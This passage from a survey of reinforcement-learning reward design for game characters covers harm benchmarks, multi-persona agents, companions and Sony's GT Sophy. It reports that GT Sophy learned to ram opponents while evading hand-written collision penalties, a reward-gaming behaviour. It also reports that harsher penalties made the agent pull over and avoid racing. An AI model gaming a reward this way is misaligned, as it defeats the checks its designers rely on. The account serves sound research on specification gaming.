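Rare behaviour is also hard to detect reliably. In the data for these classifiers, killing had about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier that caught 90 percent of killings and wrongly flagged 10 percent of everything else would flag about 90 killings and 2,000 harmless choices. The paper's classifiers averaged 88.8 percent accuracy. False alarms do less damage when the program only compares the options within one scene, but a reward that subtracted points for every flag would mostly punish innocent acts.

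Some newer work uses a large language model as the judge. In its tests on MACHIAVELLI, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check actions for the 13 kinds of violation.

Large language models can also play the games themselves. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) ran them on 25 Infocom games with the Jiminy Cricket labels. Each model played for up to 500 steps, once without help and once with the official hint booklets. The harm score adds up the seriousness of every harmful act, so a score of 18 could mean 18 minor offences or six killings.

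| Model | Progress, without and with hints | Harm, without and with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% and 70.0% | 17.2 and 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% and 68.0% | 19.1 and 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% and 61.4% | 30.4 and 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% and 60.4% | 18.7 and 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% and 60.6% | 15.9 and 25.6 |

Agents have become much more competent since 2021 and 2022, when they completed less than 4 percent of these games. The harm scores can't be compared with the older ones, because the older agents played for only 100 steps per episode. In the table, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress but Grok 4 did far more harm, so even at this level of skill, how far a player got is a poor guide to how it behaved.

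These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a public dashboard whose safety tests include MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score. Shortly after its release, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score across the safety tests, 33.6, where lower is safer. The average includes some tests unrelated to games, so it is of little use for judging how the model would behave as a character.

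### Norms for villains

All these benchmarks treat less harm as better, but a game needs thieves, bullies and murderers, and a villain who never does wrong is out of character. Even a hero may have to break some rules. In *Zork I*, the player earns points by breaking into a house and reaching its kitchen, which the labels count as harm.

The simplest way to get a villain from a norm model is to reverse its output. Al Nahian and colleagues mention this as a risk of their own method, since changing the sign of the classifier's output would produce an agent that seeks out bad behaviour. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tried something similar by training a version of GALAD to prefer commands that Delphi rated as immoral. Its harm score was 2.20, slightly below the 2.35 of CALM, which used no norm model, so the reversal didn't make the agent more harmful. It's also unclear whether a more effective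 reversal would produce a convincing villain. A thief who broke every norm would insult his customers, attack strangers and annoy his own gang, although his role only requires him to steal.

Separate categories of violation offer a better starting point. The method from Mujtaba and colleagues can encourage or discourage each category, so a designer could encourage stealing while discouraging killing. The researchers tested encouraging violations in agents that had trained with the artificial conscience. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of an agent with no conscience. Stealing, trespassing and unfairness rose only a little, so the method would have more trouble producing a character who steals than one who kills. The smaller increase may be because the games offer fewer chances for these violations.

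Stealing also tended to occur with killing and physical harm in these games, so encouraging one may increase the others unless the designer also discourages them. The formula lets the designer do both, but it gives every chosen category equal weight, and the paper tests combinations of at most two categories. The categories are also coarse. A classifier for stealing treats every theft the same, though nothing in the LIGHT thief's persona suggests that he would rob a friend.

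## How are different characters given different motives?

A norm model can change how often a character steals, but it gives every thief the same desire to steal. To give characters different motives, designers can write a list of rewarded acts for each one, or they can give each a general drive, such as curiosity or protecting the player, and let the program work out which acts serve it. A list allows close control but takes work for every new character. A drive takes less writing but may produce a character the designer didn't intend.

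### One agent with two lists

Story Shaping needed a separately trained agent for each of its personas. In *Thespian*, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) trained a single agent to play both a thief and an adventurer. They wrote the rewards by hand instead of deriving them from stories, which gave them more control over the experiment. On a map they built in LIGHT, the thief earns reward for finding a hidden dagger and for stealing, for example from the donations box in a sanctuary. The adventurer earns reward for fetching a sword and armour and for killing monsters. The characters can do these things in any order, and none is required. Both characters end the game by entering the same exit room, for a smaller reward.

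The agent builds on KG-A2C, the same text-game player that Story Shaping used, with two changes. The first is a prompt for each character, which is a list of numbers that starts out random. The program joins the prompt to the numbers that encode the current observation:

sᵢ = Wᵢᵀ [o, pᵢ]

Here o encodes the observation, pᵢ is the prompt for character i, Wᵢ is a set of trained weights, and sᵢ is the input to the rest of the network. Training adjusts the prompt along with the weights until the prompt works like an instruction to play the thief, although nobody can read it.

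The second change is that the network scores every action separately for each character. It also estimates how good the situation is for each of them. In the armoury, it can therefore rate taking the sword highly for the adventurer and poorly for the thief.

The agent trained for 10,000 games, switching between the two characters every two games. In each game, training used only the current character's rewards and corrected only that character's scores. The researchers then ran 100 games with each prompt and measured what share of each character's reward the agent collected.

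| Agent | Thief score | Adventurer score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, thief rewards only | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary agent, adventurer rewards only | 3.8% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary agent, both sets of rewards | 88.2% | 68.6% |
| Thespian, thief prompt | 92.9% | 3.8% |
| Thespian, adventurer prompt | 4.3% | 99.1% |
| Thespian, random prompt | 10.7% | 72.7% |

With the right prompt, Thespian matched the agents that had learned only one role. The ordinary agent trained on both sets of rewards went after everything, whichever character it was supposed to be. (The 3.8 percent that a character scored in the other role is probably the reward for reaching the exit, since it never varied.)

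The ordinary agent was a weak baseline because it had no input telling it which character it was playing, so it could not have kept the roles apart. A fairer test would have given it a simple label for the current role. The researchers also did not test the prompt and the separate action scores individually, so it is unclear whether their agent needed both. They describe the random prompt as scoring poorly in either role, but 72.7 percent of the adventurer's reward is a high score. They suggest that the map itself may draw the agent towards the adventurer's branch.

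All these games took place on the map the agent had trained on. The results show that one network can store two routines without mixing them up, but not that the thief would recognise something worth stealing in another town.

The thief also isn't penalized for doing an adventurer's work, such as killing a dragon. He avoids it only because it takes time and discounting makes later rewards worth less, which is also why the man in *9:05* avoided the shower. To create a cowardly thief who runs from dragons, a designer would need to add a penalty for fighting them or a reward for escaping to the list.

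### A third character from the first two

Cui and colleagues then asked whether the agent could learn a new character quickly by drawing on the two it had already learned. Further training alone would probably overwrite the old roles, so they froze the trained network and added a small attention layer. This layer weights the two old characters according to the current situation, averages their action scores using those weights, and turns the result into probabilities.

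Suppose the thief scores taking the sword in the armoury at 1 and going north at 3, while the adventurer scores them at 5 and 2. If the layer gives the thief a weight of 0.25 and the adventurer 0.75, taking the sword gets a combined score of 4 and going north gets 2.25, so the new character will probably take the sword. In the sanctuary, the layer can learn to give the thief more weight than the adventurer.

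The new character, a rogue, earned reward for everything on both lists. The researchers rearranged the map in three ways, with the thief's activities first, the adventurer's first, or the two alternating, and allowed 3,000 training steps on each. On two of the maps, the attention layer had reached a good policy after 1,500 steps. An unfrozen copy of the agent took about 15,000 steps to do equally well, hence the claim of tenfold faster learning. The copy also quickly lost the ability to play a plain thief or a plain adventurer. Training it on all three characters in rotation prevented this but took more than 40,000 steps.

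On the map that put the thief's activities first, the layer still learned faster than the unfrozen copy but had not finished learning when training stopped. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the order of the original training, which ended with the thief and left the agent slightly biased towards him. Early thefts then strengthened that bias before the rogue had reached any monsters.

A rogue is about the easiest blend to choose, because everything he does is already right for one of the old characters. The ordinary agent in the first experiment behaved much like a rogue, and failed because it chased every reward. A new character with preferences that neither old character has would be harder. If the thief and the adventurer both score leaving the room above hugging the priest, no weighted average of their scores can rank the hug first. The rogue also learns his own prompt, which might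 shift the underlying scores, but the experiment did not require it to. The designer still has to write a list of rewards for each new character, since the attention layer saves only training time.

Two other designs failed. When the layer blended the characters' prompts instead of their action scores, the agent played whichever character had the larger weight. Blending probabilities instead of raw scores gave worse results because converting the scores to probabilities removed some of the differences between good and bad actions.

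### Motives in words

*How to Motivate Your Dragon* (Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project in LIGHT, trained agents that could both speak and act. Cui and colleagues explain that these agents could learn to play different characters because the description of the world they received included a written motivation, which gave the character's type and goal. They consider this the work closest to their own, and note that Thespian does not need a written motivation once it has learned a prompt.

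That difference matters less to a designer than it may seem, because Thespian's goals are still explicit. The designer writes them as rewards before training instead of as text during play. An advantage of a written motivation is that a designer can read and change it. In principle, an agent that has learned to use such descriptions could also play a character it wasn't trained on, and researchers have since trained shared policies on hundreds of personas. Thespian's prompts can't be used this way, because a new prompt has no meaning until the agent is trained with it.

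### A guard's duty and a fighter's reward

A character can also have motives that rise and fall as it acts. In *Using Behaviour Patterns to Generate Scripts for Computer Role-Playing Games*, Cutumisu (2009) built such a guard for BioWare's role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights*. The guard has three motives (Duty, Tiredness and Threat) and three behaviours (patrolling, resting and checking what he guards). The values of the motives set the probability of each behaviour, and each behaviour changes those values.

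In the simplest case, each motive drives one behaviour. If Duty is 6, Tiredness is 3 and Threat is 1, the guard patrols with a probability of 60 percent. Patrolling lowers Duty and raises the other two. If the values become 4, 4 and 2, he is as likely to rest as to patrol. A designer could make a lazier guard by letting Tiredness rise faster.

This guard does not learn. The designer has to name the motives, set their starting values and decide how each behaviour changes them. Cutumisu notes that motives of this sort record little about past actions and nothing about how those actions turned out. A guard whose patrols always fail will therefore keep patrolling.

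Her learning algorithm, ALeRT, was meant to overcome this limit. She tested it on fighters because a fight has a clear winner, whereas there may be no best way to patrol. After each round, the fighter receives

r = 2 × (share of hit points after the round − share before it)

where the share is the fighter's own hit points divided by the total for both sides. If two fighters start with 50 points each and the round leaves them with 40 and 20, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the reward is 0.33. When the fighters start out equal, the rewards add up to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, because all the shares in between cancel out. A fighter therefore can't gain by dragging out the fight.

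ALeRT changes a standard learning method, Sarsa(λ), to adapt faster while the game is running. Each action has its own learning rate, which controls how far one result can change the fighter's estimate of that action. The rate rises when the estimate keeps being wrong in the same direction, a sign that the world has changed, and falls when the errors look random. The fighter also experiments by choosing between 0.5 and 2 percent of its actions at random, more after losing and fewer after winning.

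In the tests, a fighter could attack at close range, shoot, or drink a healing or speed potion. With close-range equipment, ALeRT nearly matched an opponent that Cutumisu had programmed to play the best strategy, winning 48 percent of fights after the first 100. Two versions of ordinary Sarsa(λ) reached only 34 and 38 percent after 500. Against the game's own, weaker fighter, ordinary Sarsa(λ) won 92 percent to ALeRT's 70. Cutumisu sees no harm in this, because an opponent should challenge players rather than crush them. But even 100 fights are far more than most players will have with a single character.

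ALeRT gives every fighter the same motive, to win, and lets each one learn its own tactics. The designer still has to supply the reward, the available actions and the facts a fighter can consider, such as whether it has lost more than half its hit points. ScriptEase, the authoring tool that Cutumisu extended, provides defaults for combat. A guard that learns was still only planned in 2009, partly because patrolling has no natural end at which to judge it.

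### A companion with an opinion of the player

Everyday behaviour required a different reward from fighting. In *Neverwinter Nights*, a companion told to disarm a trap always tries, however dangerous the trap is. *Generating Adaptive Companion Behaviors Using Reinforcement Learning in Games* (Sharifi, 2010) describes a companion that can refuse. It learns from two rewards, one for what happens to it and one for what the player thinks of its action.

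The companion can disarm a trap, mark it, warn the player or keep quiet. Disarming an easy trap succeeds 80 percent of the time and earns experience points. Disarming a hard trap succeeds 10 percent of the time, and in 80 percent of attempts the companion loses between a fifth and almost a third of its health. Marking a trap is less risky but earns no experience. Once the companion has chosen, the player may praise it, criticise it or give it a gift.

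The program multiplies the value of the player's reaction by the companion's approval of the player, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose praise is worth 1 and the likely injury −0.5. Obeying is then worth 0.3 at an approval of 0.8, but −0.3 at an approval of 0.2. One companion can therefore obey an order that another refuses.

Approval rises when the companion succeeds at something the player ordered and falls when it fails or has to refuse. The size of each change is

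ΔA = (−16A² + 16A + 1) / 100

which gives 0.05 when approval is at 0.5 and 0.01 at either extreme. (The thesis gives these values as 0.5 and 0.1, ten times what its formula produces.) A companion that strongly likes or dislikes the player is therefore slow to change its mind. All of the companion's decisions use the same approval, so a player who keeps sending it into traps may later find it unwilling to pick pockets. Sharifi also describes how a companion might stop mentioning traps, because each time it did so the player ordered it to disarm them.

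Here characters differ because players have treated them differently, so the designer does not need to write a separate list for each one. But the designer still has to define every type of decision, including the events that trigger it, the possible actions, their rewards and the relevant facts about the game. To decide when to move stealthily, the companion considers 22 such facts. Sharifi tested the companion with four types of modelled players (independent, rogue, selfish and cautious). Such tests can show whether a companion adapts to how it is treated, but only real players can judge whether it seems to have a personality.

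### Curious characters

In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Merrick and Maher (2009) wanted the merchants, innkeepers and tradesmen of large online worlds to choose their own tasks. These characters chop wood or drink from the same mug until a player speaks to them. A designer cannot write rules for everything they might encounter in a world such as *Second Life*, where players can build new objects at any time.

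Merrick and Maher base the reward on models of human motivation such as curiosity, interest and competence. Broadly, curiosity and interest draw a character towards things it does not yet know well, and competence motivates it to master what it has started. The character picks out a task in its surroundings, learns a repeating cycle of behaviour that accomplishes it, and can later turn to something else. Microsoft researchers had already trained fighters for the game *Tao Feng*, but Merrick and Maher point out that a fixed reward for fighting prevented those characters from learning any other skill.

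Most of the curiosity bonuses described earlier were meant to help the agent earn a higher score. In motivated RL, curiosity is part of the character and keeps shaping its behaviour. Merrick and Maher argue that one agent model can produce many different characters, since each develops according to its own experiences. The designer writes the motivation model and decides what the characters can sense and do, but does not write any tasks.

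That is also the main weakness for a game with a plot, because a designer who needs a thief by the second chapter can't wait for one to emerge. Sharifi raises this objection to related work by Merrick and adds that the characters learn slowly and may need five hours to adapt to a change. This may be acceptable in an online world that runs for months, but a companion has to adapt within a few steps.

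### Helping or hindering the player

Another general drive concerns what the player is able to do. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can affect the state of the world a few turns later. For someone in state s who can take n actions in a row, it is

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S′)

where Aⁿ is the sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows it, and I is the mutual information between them, which is how much the resulting state reveals about the actions chosen. The maximum covers every way of choosing among the sequences. If nothing in the game happens by chance, the formula reduces to

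E(s) = log₂(number of different states the agent can bring about in n actions)

Suppose a player in a narrow corridor can step left, step right or stay where she is. Looking one action ahead, she can reach three states, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If another character stands directly to her left, she can reach only two states, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If characters block her on both sides, her empowerment is zero, because every action leaves her in the same place. It is also zero if she is dead. Random events don't add to empowerment. If the wind blew her left or right whatever she did, several states could follow, but she would have no influence over which.

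Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge used this measure with colleagues to create companions, and in 2018 they worked with Julian Togelius on adversaries. In simplified form, the NPC compares its possible actions by the value of

w₁ E(player) + w₂ E(NPC)

and takes the best one. With a positive w₁, it behaves like a companion. In the corridor, it steps back to let the player through, although nobody has written a rule about blocking people's way. It will also try to stop a monster from killing her. With a negative w₁, it becomes an adversary that blocks corridors or attacks. The second term gives the NPC a reason to keep itself alive.

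The NPC uses the game's own rules to work out the consequences of its actions, so it does not need to learn from experience. The designer does not list helpful or harmful acts, but must choose the two weights and how far ahead to look, and provide a model that can predict future states. Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation, because with five possible actions there are 15,625 sequences of six.

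The 2018 study was a qualitative look at how the adversary used different levels and abilities in a dungeon game, and it did not measure whether players found the character convincing. Empowerment also limits which characters a designer can create. It counts the player's options regardless of their value to her, so a door to the treasury matters no more than a door to a cupboard unless it leads to more states within the n actions. The formula can give friends and enemies different motives, but it can't do the same for a thief and a thug.

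### A personality in three sentences

A language model can now turn a description of a character into a reward that motivates it. *PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot dog. The designer describes the dog's personality in three sentences, and the language model uses them to set an intrinsic reward, which the program adds to the task reward. For example, an energetic dog would earn reward for exploring, while a lazy one would lose reward for unnecessary movement. At the end of each day, the language model reviews a record of what the dog did, sets goals for the next day and adjusts the reward. It might increase the reward for resting or add a penalty for exploring on a low battery.

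The fighters learned by trial and error, but the dog's behaviour comes from a language model. During preparation, this model searches through possible actions and estimates how much reward each will bring. A much smaller model then learns to copy its choices, so the robot can make a decision in 0.15 seconds.

Liu and colleagues ran a real robot dog in an office building, where it used lifts and stairs. Because long physical trials would have been expensive and risky, they compared personalities only in a simulator, which had hand-written rules for battery use and motor temperature. The five personalities were lazy, playful, cautious, working and curious. Over three simulated days, resting rose from 14.5 to 49.8 percent of the lazy dog's actions, and the cautious dog never explored.

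The playful dog became less playful as the language model strengthened the penalties for running down the battery, with exploring falling from 29.2 to 17.1 percent of its actions. All five dogs ran out of power on the first day. By the third, they all lasted 24 hours and finished with at least 72 percent charge, so they may have become more careful than necessary. A designer who wants a reckless character would have to keep the daily review from correcting the recklessness.

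In another test, the researchers put each personality in the same situation ten times. With a full battery and nothing to do at home, the lazy dog always rested, while the playful one explored half the time. When ordered to explore on a low battery, the lazy dog never rested, and all ten of its choices fell into a category that combines exploring and showing affection. The playful dog explored eight times. When someone asked for affection, four of the five personalities responded identically every time. The descriptions influenced behaviour when the dogs were free to choose, but a direct request could outweigh them.

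The designer of such a character no longer writes reward values, but someone still has to write the language model's instructions and define the character's actions. The robot has 19 actions, eight of which express emotions, and every personality is limited to them. The paper reports no test in which observers guessed a dog's personality from its behaviour, as participants in the Story Shaping study did. That would be the more useful test for a game character, because players see only the character's behaviour, not its three sentences.

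## How are manners and playing styles rewarded in real-time and commercial games?

Most of the rewards described so far were tested in text games, on small maps or in simulators that are not played as games. Gran Turismo, Sony's series of racing simulators, has realistic physics, millions of players and a code of manners that human judges enforce. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI, a research division of the company, trained an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), to beat top players while respecting that code.

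### Who is to blame for a collision?

Racing drivers may defend their position, but they should not make passing impossible or risk a crash to stay in front. Some accidental contact is normal. Human judges called stewards review each incident and decide whether to penalise anyone. The game then makes a penalised car slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. The rules are ambiguous, so stewards consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars involved.

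GT Sophy received a signal from the game whenever its car touched another, but nothing that showed who was at fault. Fault is hard to work out from the cars' positions and speeds alone, because it depends partly on what a sensible driver would have expected. Suppose GT Sophy is closely following a human driver who brakes for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would. GT Sophy may hit the human's car from behind, and it will get the penalty even though the human braked too early, because the driver behind should have allowed for that.

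Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes failed first attempts in which the agent lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. The agent sometimes braked when opponents came near, or gave way to them. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

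The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they talked to stewards and wrote rules by hand. Under every version, the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public race, it was ramming cars out of its way in tests against expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The team was told that such an agent would be thrown out of the event.

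### The penalties that worked

In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches, with a small penalty for any collision and larger ones for clearly bad collisions. Wurman and colleagues give three collision terms:

- **Any collision:** −1 whenever the agent's car touches another.
- **Rear-end collision:** −Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖². Here cᵢ is 1 if the agent has collided with car i, aᵢ is 1 if that car is in front, and v and vᵢ are the two cars' velocities. Hitting a car with twice the difference in speed costs four times as much.
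- **Unsporting collision:** −1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a bend without having been hit from behind. The team used this term only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars can exceed 300 km/h.

The small penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to every contact. The other two penalties let the team punish obvious offences heavily without teaching the agent to avoid every car. On Sarthe, raising the penalty for any collision had made the agent very timid.

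Five more terms cover the driving itself. The main one rewards progress along the centre line of the track, and two others penalise hitting walls and letting the tyres slip. The penalty for leaving the track depends on speed, because cutting a corner quickly can gain a lot of ground. On two of the three tracks it is

−(time off course) × speed²

so a moment off the track at 200 km/h costs four times as much as one at 100. On Sarthe the squared speeds would have produced huge values, so the team used plain speed and doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes, where corners were easy to cut. The agent also earned no progress reward while it was off the track.

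The last term rewards the agent for gaining ground on a nearby opponent and penalizes it equally for losing ground. Without a reward for passing, the agent learned to follow a fast car instead of risking a collision to overtake it. Because gains and losses cancel out, the agent could not earn extra reward by repeatedly falling back and passing the same car.

The team tuned the weights by hand, separately for each track. When they removed parts of the collision penalties and retrained the agent, it became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged its driving much too unsportsmanlike. An earlier Gran Turismo agent had faced the same conflict. In Song, Lin and colleagues' *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one weight balances aggressive overtaking against the penalty for collisions.

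The agent's manners depended on its training opponents as well as its reward. Sony AI trained five agents against each of several kinds of opponent. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later met GT Sophy. Those that practised against reckless drivers learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away and raced poorly. Agents that practised against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved learned ones did best at both avoiding collisions and racing. This helps explain why a penalty for any collision made the agent timid early on but not later, when it drove better and had better opponents to learn from.

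### Two races against human drivers

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on three tracks. Teams scored points for finishing positions, and the race at Sarthe counted double. The humans won by 86 points to 70, although GT Sophy took first place in the other two races. The agents received two collision penalties and one warning, while the humans received one penalty.

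The rematch was 111 days later, and Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) explains what the team changed in between. Most of the changes dealt with hesitation and loss of control. On the last lap at Sarthe, one GT Sophy car had passed Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him back through. Its training opponents had been too slow to pass it again, so it had little practice at defending. The agents also slowed down when another car was about 60 metres ahead and posed no danger. The program used one policy for driving alone and another for traffic, and switching between them in the middle of a turn made one car spin off.

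The team replaced the two policies with a single deeper network and removed an input that indicated only that a car was ahead, at any distance. It gave the agent more practice at catching distant cars, trained it against better opponents, and added tests to reject timid versions. Wurman and colleagues also mention small changes to the rewards but do not specify them.

On 21 October, GT Sophy beat the same players on the same tracks by 104 points to 52, but it did not clearly drive more politely than before. At Sarthe alone, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to show which side drove more fairly, but GT Sophy's improved score evidently came from better racing.

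GT Sophy still lacked patience. When an opponent was about to serve a penalty, it tried hard to pass, whereas an experienced human might have waited for the other car to slow down. Its discount factor, γ = 0.9896, may have contributed. At ten decisions per second, a reward about 6.6 seconds away counted half as much as an immediate one.

### GT Sophy as a product

According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the agent first appeared in *Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023, on four circuits. It became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1, in March 2025, let players choose its cars and tracks and adjust the cars' tuning. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid expansion for the PlayStation 5. *Gran Turismo 7 reveals huge free Spec IV update* (2026) reports that Polyphony Digital plans to release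 the next version in December 2026.

A racing agent that beats champions would beat most customers in every race, so beating champions is no longer the main aim. Sony AI says it trained version 2.1 to show more sportsmanship and "temperament" and to give both beginners and experts an enjoyable race. It has not published the commercial versions' rewards or any measurements of their manners.

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, trained a research agent that sees the road through a camera view. Four years after the first race, they still gave it a fixed penalty for touching another car, plus a further penalty based on the difference in speed, regardless of who was at fault.

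Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write the reward from the instruction to win while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". An agent failed their test if its car spent longer touching other cars, or longer off the track, than any of five GT Sophy agents. When one of the researchers watched the best agent after each round and wrote comments for the language model, all ten final agents passed, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten passed.

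Time spent touching other cars is a poor measure of who caused the contact, and it misses unfair blocking. Human judgement is also imperfect. When Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents against the same instruction, two people who saw the same pair agreed about 79 percent of the time. The team also used its system to train one car to drift through corners and another to race in reverse. Each needed only one run to succeed, as judged by humans, probably because both styles are much easier to recognise than good sportsmanship.

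### Three ways to fight

At the South Korean publisher NCSOFT, Oh, Rho and colleagues trained characters for one-on-one duels in the online game *Blade & Soul*. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how they made an aggressive, a balanced and a defensive fighter by changing the reward. They varied the penalties for taking a long time and for keeping a distance, and how much a fighter's own health mattered compared with its opponent's. The aggressive fighter, for example, had more reason to close in and finish the fight quickly.

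The three fighters also trained against each other, so each had to cope with different styles. They won 62 percent of their matches against five professional players. This shows that a fighter can have a distinct style and still be strong, but not whether players noticed the style. The designers had an easier job than the Gran Turismo team because the game already records time, distance and health, none of which requires a judgement about blame.

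### Choosing a style by watching it

Many styles have no obvious measurement. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, propose that designers pick out the behaviour they want from short clips instead of writing a formula for it. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes their prototype, in which a character has to walk around two walls to reach a goal. An agent rewarded for arriving quickly scraped along the walls. The researchers, acting as designers, wanted it to take a more central path, as a human player might.

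An engineer first trains the character to do the task. The program shows the designer two clips of it moving, and the designer chooses the one closer to the desired style or marks them as equal. A second network learns from these choices to predict how well each situation fits the style. The program adds this prediction to the task reward as a style reward and continues to train the character. The designer then compares new clips. Because the character can already do the task, each change of style takes much less training than starting again would.

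The prototype learned the central path from 50 comparisons. But the researchers judged its style by its average distance from the nearest wall, which a program can easily calculate. The result shows that comparisons can recover a simple preference, but it is weaker evidence that they would work for a stealthy or boisterous character. Aytemiz and colleagues point out that each choice supplies only one bit of information, and Microsoft Research expects more complex styles to need more comparisons.

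### Combining style with the task

In the first attempts, the style reward outweighed the task, so the character could earn the most by ignoring the goal and going to the point farthest from the walls. The team then used potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the style score instead of the score itself, and reports that the character reached the goal and showed the desired style.

This is puzzling, because a bonus of that kind provably leaves the best policy unchanged. If scraping along the wall was best before, it should still have been best. Microsoft Research's description of the method suggests one explanation. It says that the program subtracts the previous step's style score from the current one, which gives a bonus of φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is the style score. The protected form is γφ(s′) − φ(s). The difference between the two is

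(1 − γ)φ(s′)

If γ were 0.99, the character would keep 1 percent of the style score as ordinary reward at every step, which could make a central path worthwhile. If the actual program did include γ, the style may have survived only because training stopped before the character had fully returned to the shortest path.

The researchers' third proposal openly trades some task performance for style. The designer sets the lowest acceptable task reward, and the program adjusts the weight of the style reward to stay above it. From Microsoft Research's description, the weight is

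w = w_max × (J − J_min) / (J_start − J_min)

where J is the current task reward, J_start is its value before style training, and J_min is the designer's minimum. With a starting value of 150 and a minimum of 110, style has its full weight at first, half its weight when the task reward has fallen to 130, and none at 110. This reverses the approach of Roy and colleagues at Ubisoft, who set limits on behaviour and maximised the task reward.

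The researchers tried minimum task rewards from 110 to 150. The lower the minimum, the farther the character stayed from the walls. At 150 its behavior barely changed, because it could not give up any task reward. A designer can understand a minimum more easily than a weight. For instance, if a character loses one point per second, a minimum of −15 means it must arrive within 15 seconds. Microsoft Research had not yet tested any of these tools with working designers.

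Devlin later worked with Adam Jelley and others on a more realistic test, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024). Their agent saw only the images on the screen and learned to play part of a modern console game by imitating people. The human players had behaved in several ways at this point in the game, and the agent copied all of them. The researchers then trained a reward model on preferences between examples of the agent's play and used RL to make the agent behave consistently in one of these ways. The preferences selected behaviour already in the human data, which is easier than teaching the agent a manner no player had shown.

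### What people still decide by hand

Takuma Seno, an engineer on the project, calls GT Sophy one of the first deep RL agents to become a permanent part of a console game. People still controlled much of the process. For the 2021 races, they chose which situations the agent practised in and how often each one appeared. A committee studied test results and videos to choose among the trained versions, and test drivers raced against the finalists. In the October race at Sarthe, the agent started with a policy chosen for its behaviour in the crowded first corners. After 2,100 metres, a fixed rule switched it to a more competitive policy.

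Sestini and colleagues likewise kept hand-written rules around the learned parts of Electronic Arts' goalkeeper and soldiers. Aytemiz and colleagues explain that designers prefer such rules because a character that does something out of place can break the player's belief in the game's world, so they need to control how it behaves in many circumstances. Designers are also often separate from the engineers who build the AI, and it is unrealistic to expect them to learn enough RL to adjust a reward themselves.

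Retraining is also slow. According to Ma and colleagues, training a standard GT Sophy agent takes about ten days with one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. One possible remedy is to adjust the trained driver's choices during the race instead of retraining it. Sony AI describes a 2024 method, Residual-MPPI, that adds a short-range planner to GT Sophy's policy. With data from as few as 100 laps, it can make the car drive more conservatively or stay on the track more reliably. The retraining method it was compared with needed 80,000 laps.

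## What changes when a language model writes the reward, judges the behaviour or plays the character?

A designer who does not know enough RL to adjust a reward could instead tell a language model in ordinary words what the character should do. The model can write the reward function, judge the agent's behaviour, or play the character itself without a reward.

### Writing the reward as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. Their program gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense and do. GPT-4 returns 16 reward functions. The program trains a robot on each one that runs without errors, then scores the results with a fitness function, F, like the one Singh and colleagues used, though here F measures success at the task. The program then gives GPT-4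 the best of the 16 and a summary of how training went, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. After five rounds, the program keeps the reward function with the highest fitness. The researchers ran five searches for each task, so a task could involve 400 candidate reward functions.

Each reward function has to list its parts separately, such as a reward for turning an object to the right angle and a penalty for spinning it too fast. The training summary shows how the value of each part changed during training, so GPT-4 can rescale or replace a part that had no effect. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

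The resulting rewards did better than those written by the researchers who designed the tasks on 83 percent of 29 tasks. But a person still had to supply F, which is easy when the task is to turn a cup by 180 degrees. If F instead measures how quickly the man in *9:05* reaches the office, GPT-4 may well include a reward for showering, but the search will favour a version without it.

A person watching the robot can also replace F. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run this way, with written comments after each round. Twenty people then compared videos, and a large majority preferred this robot, although it ran a little slower than the one from the automatic search. Similarly, in the later work on Gran Turismo, a researcher's comments produced better agents than a language model's did.

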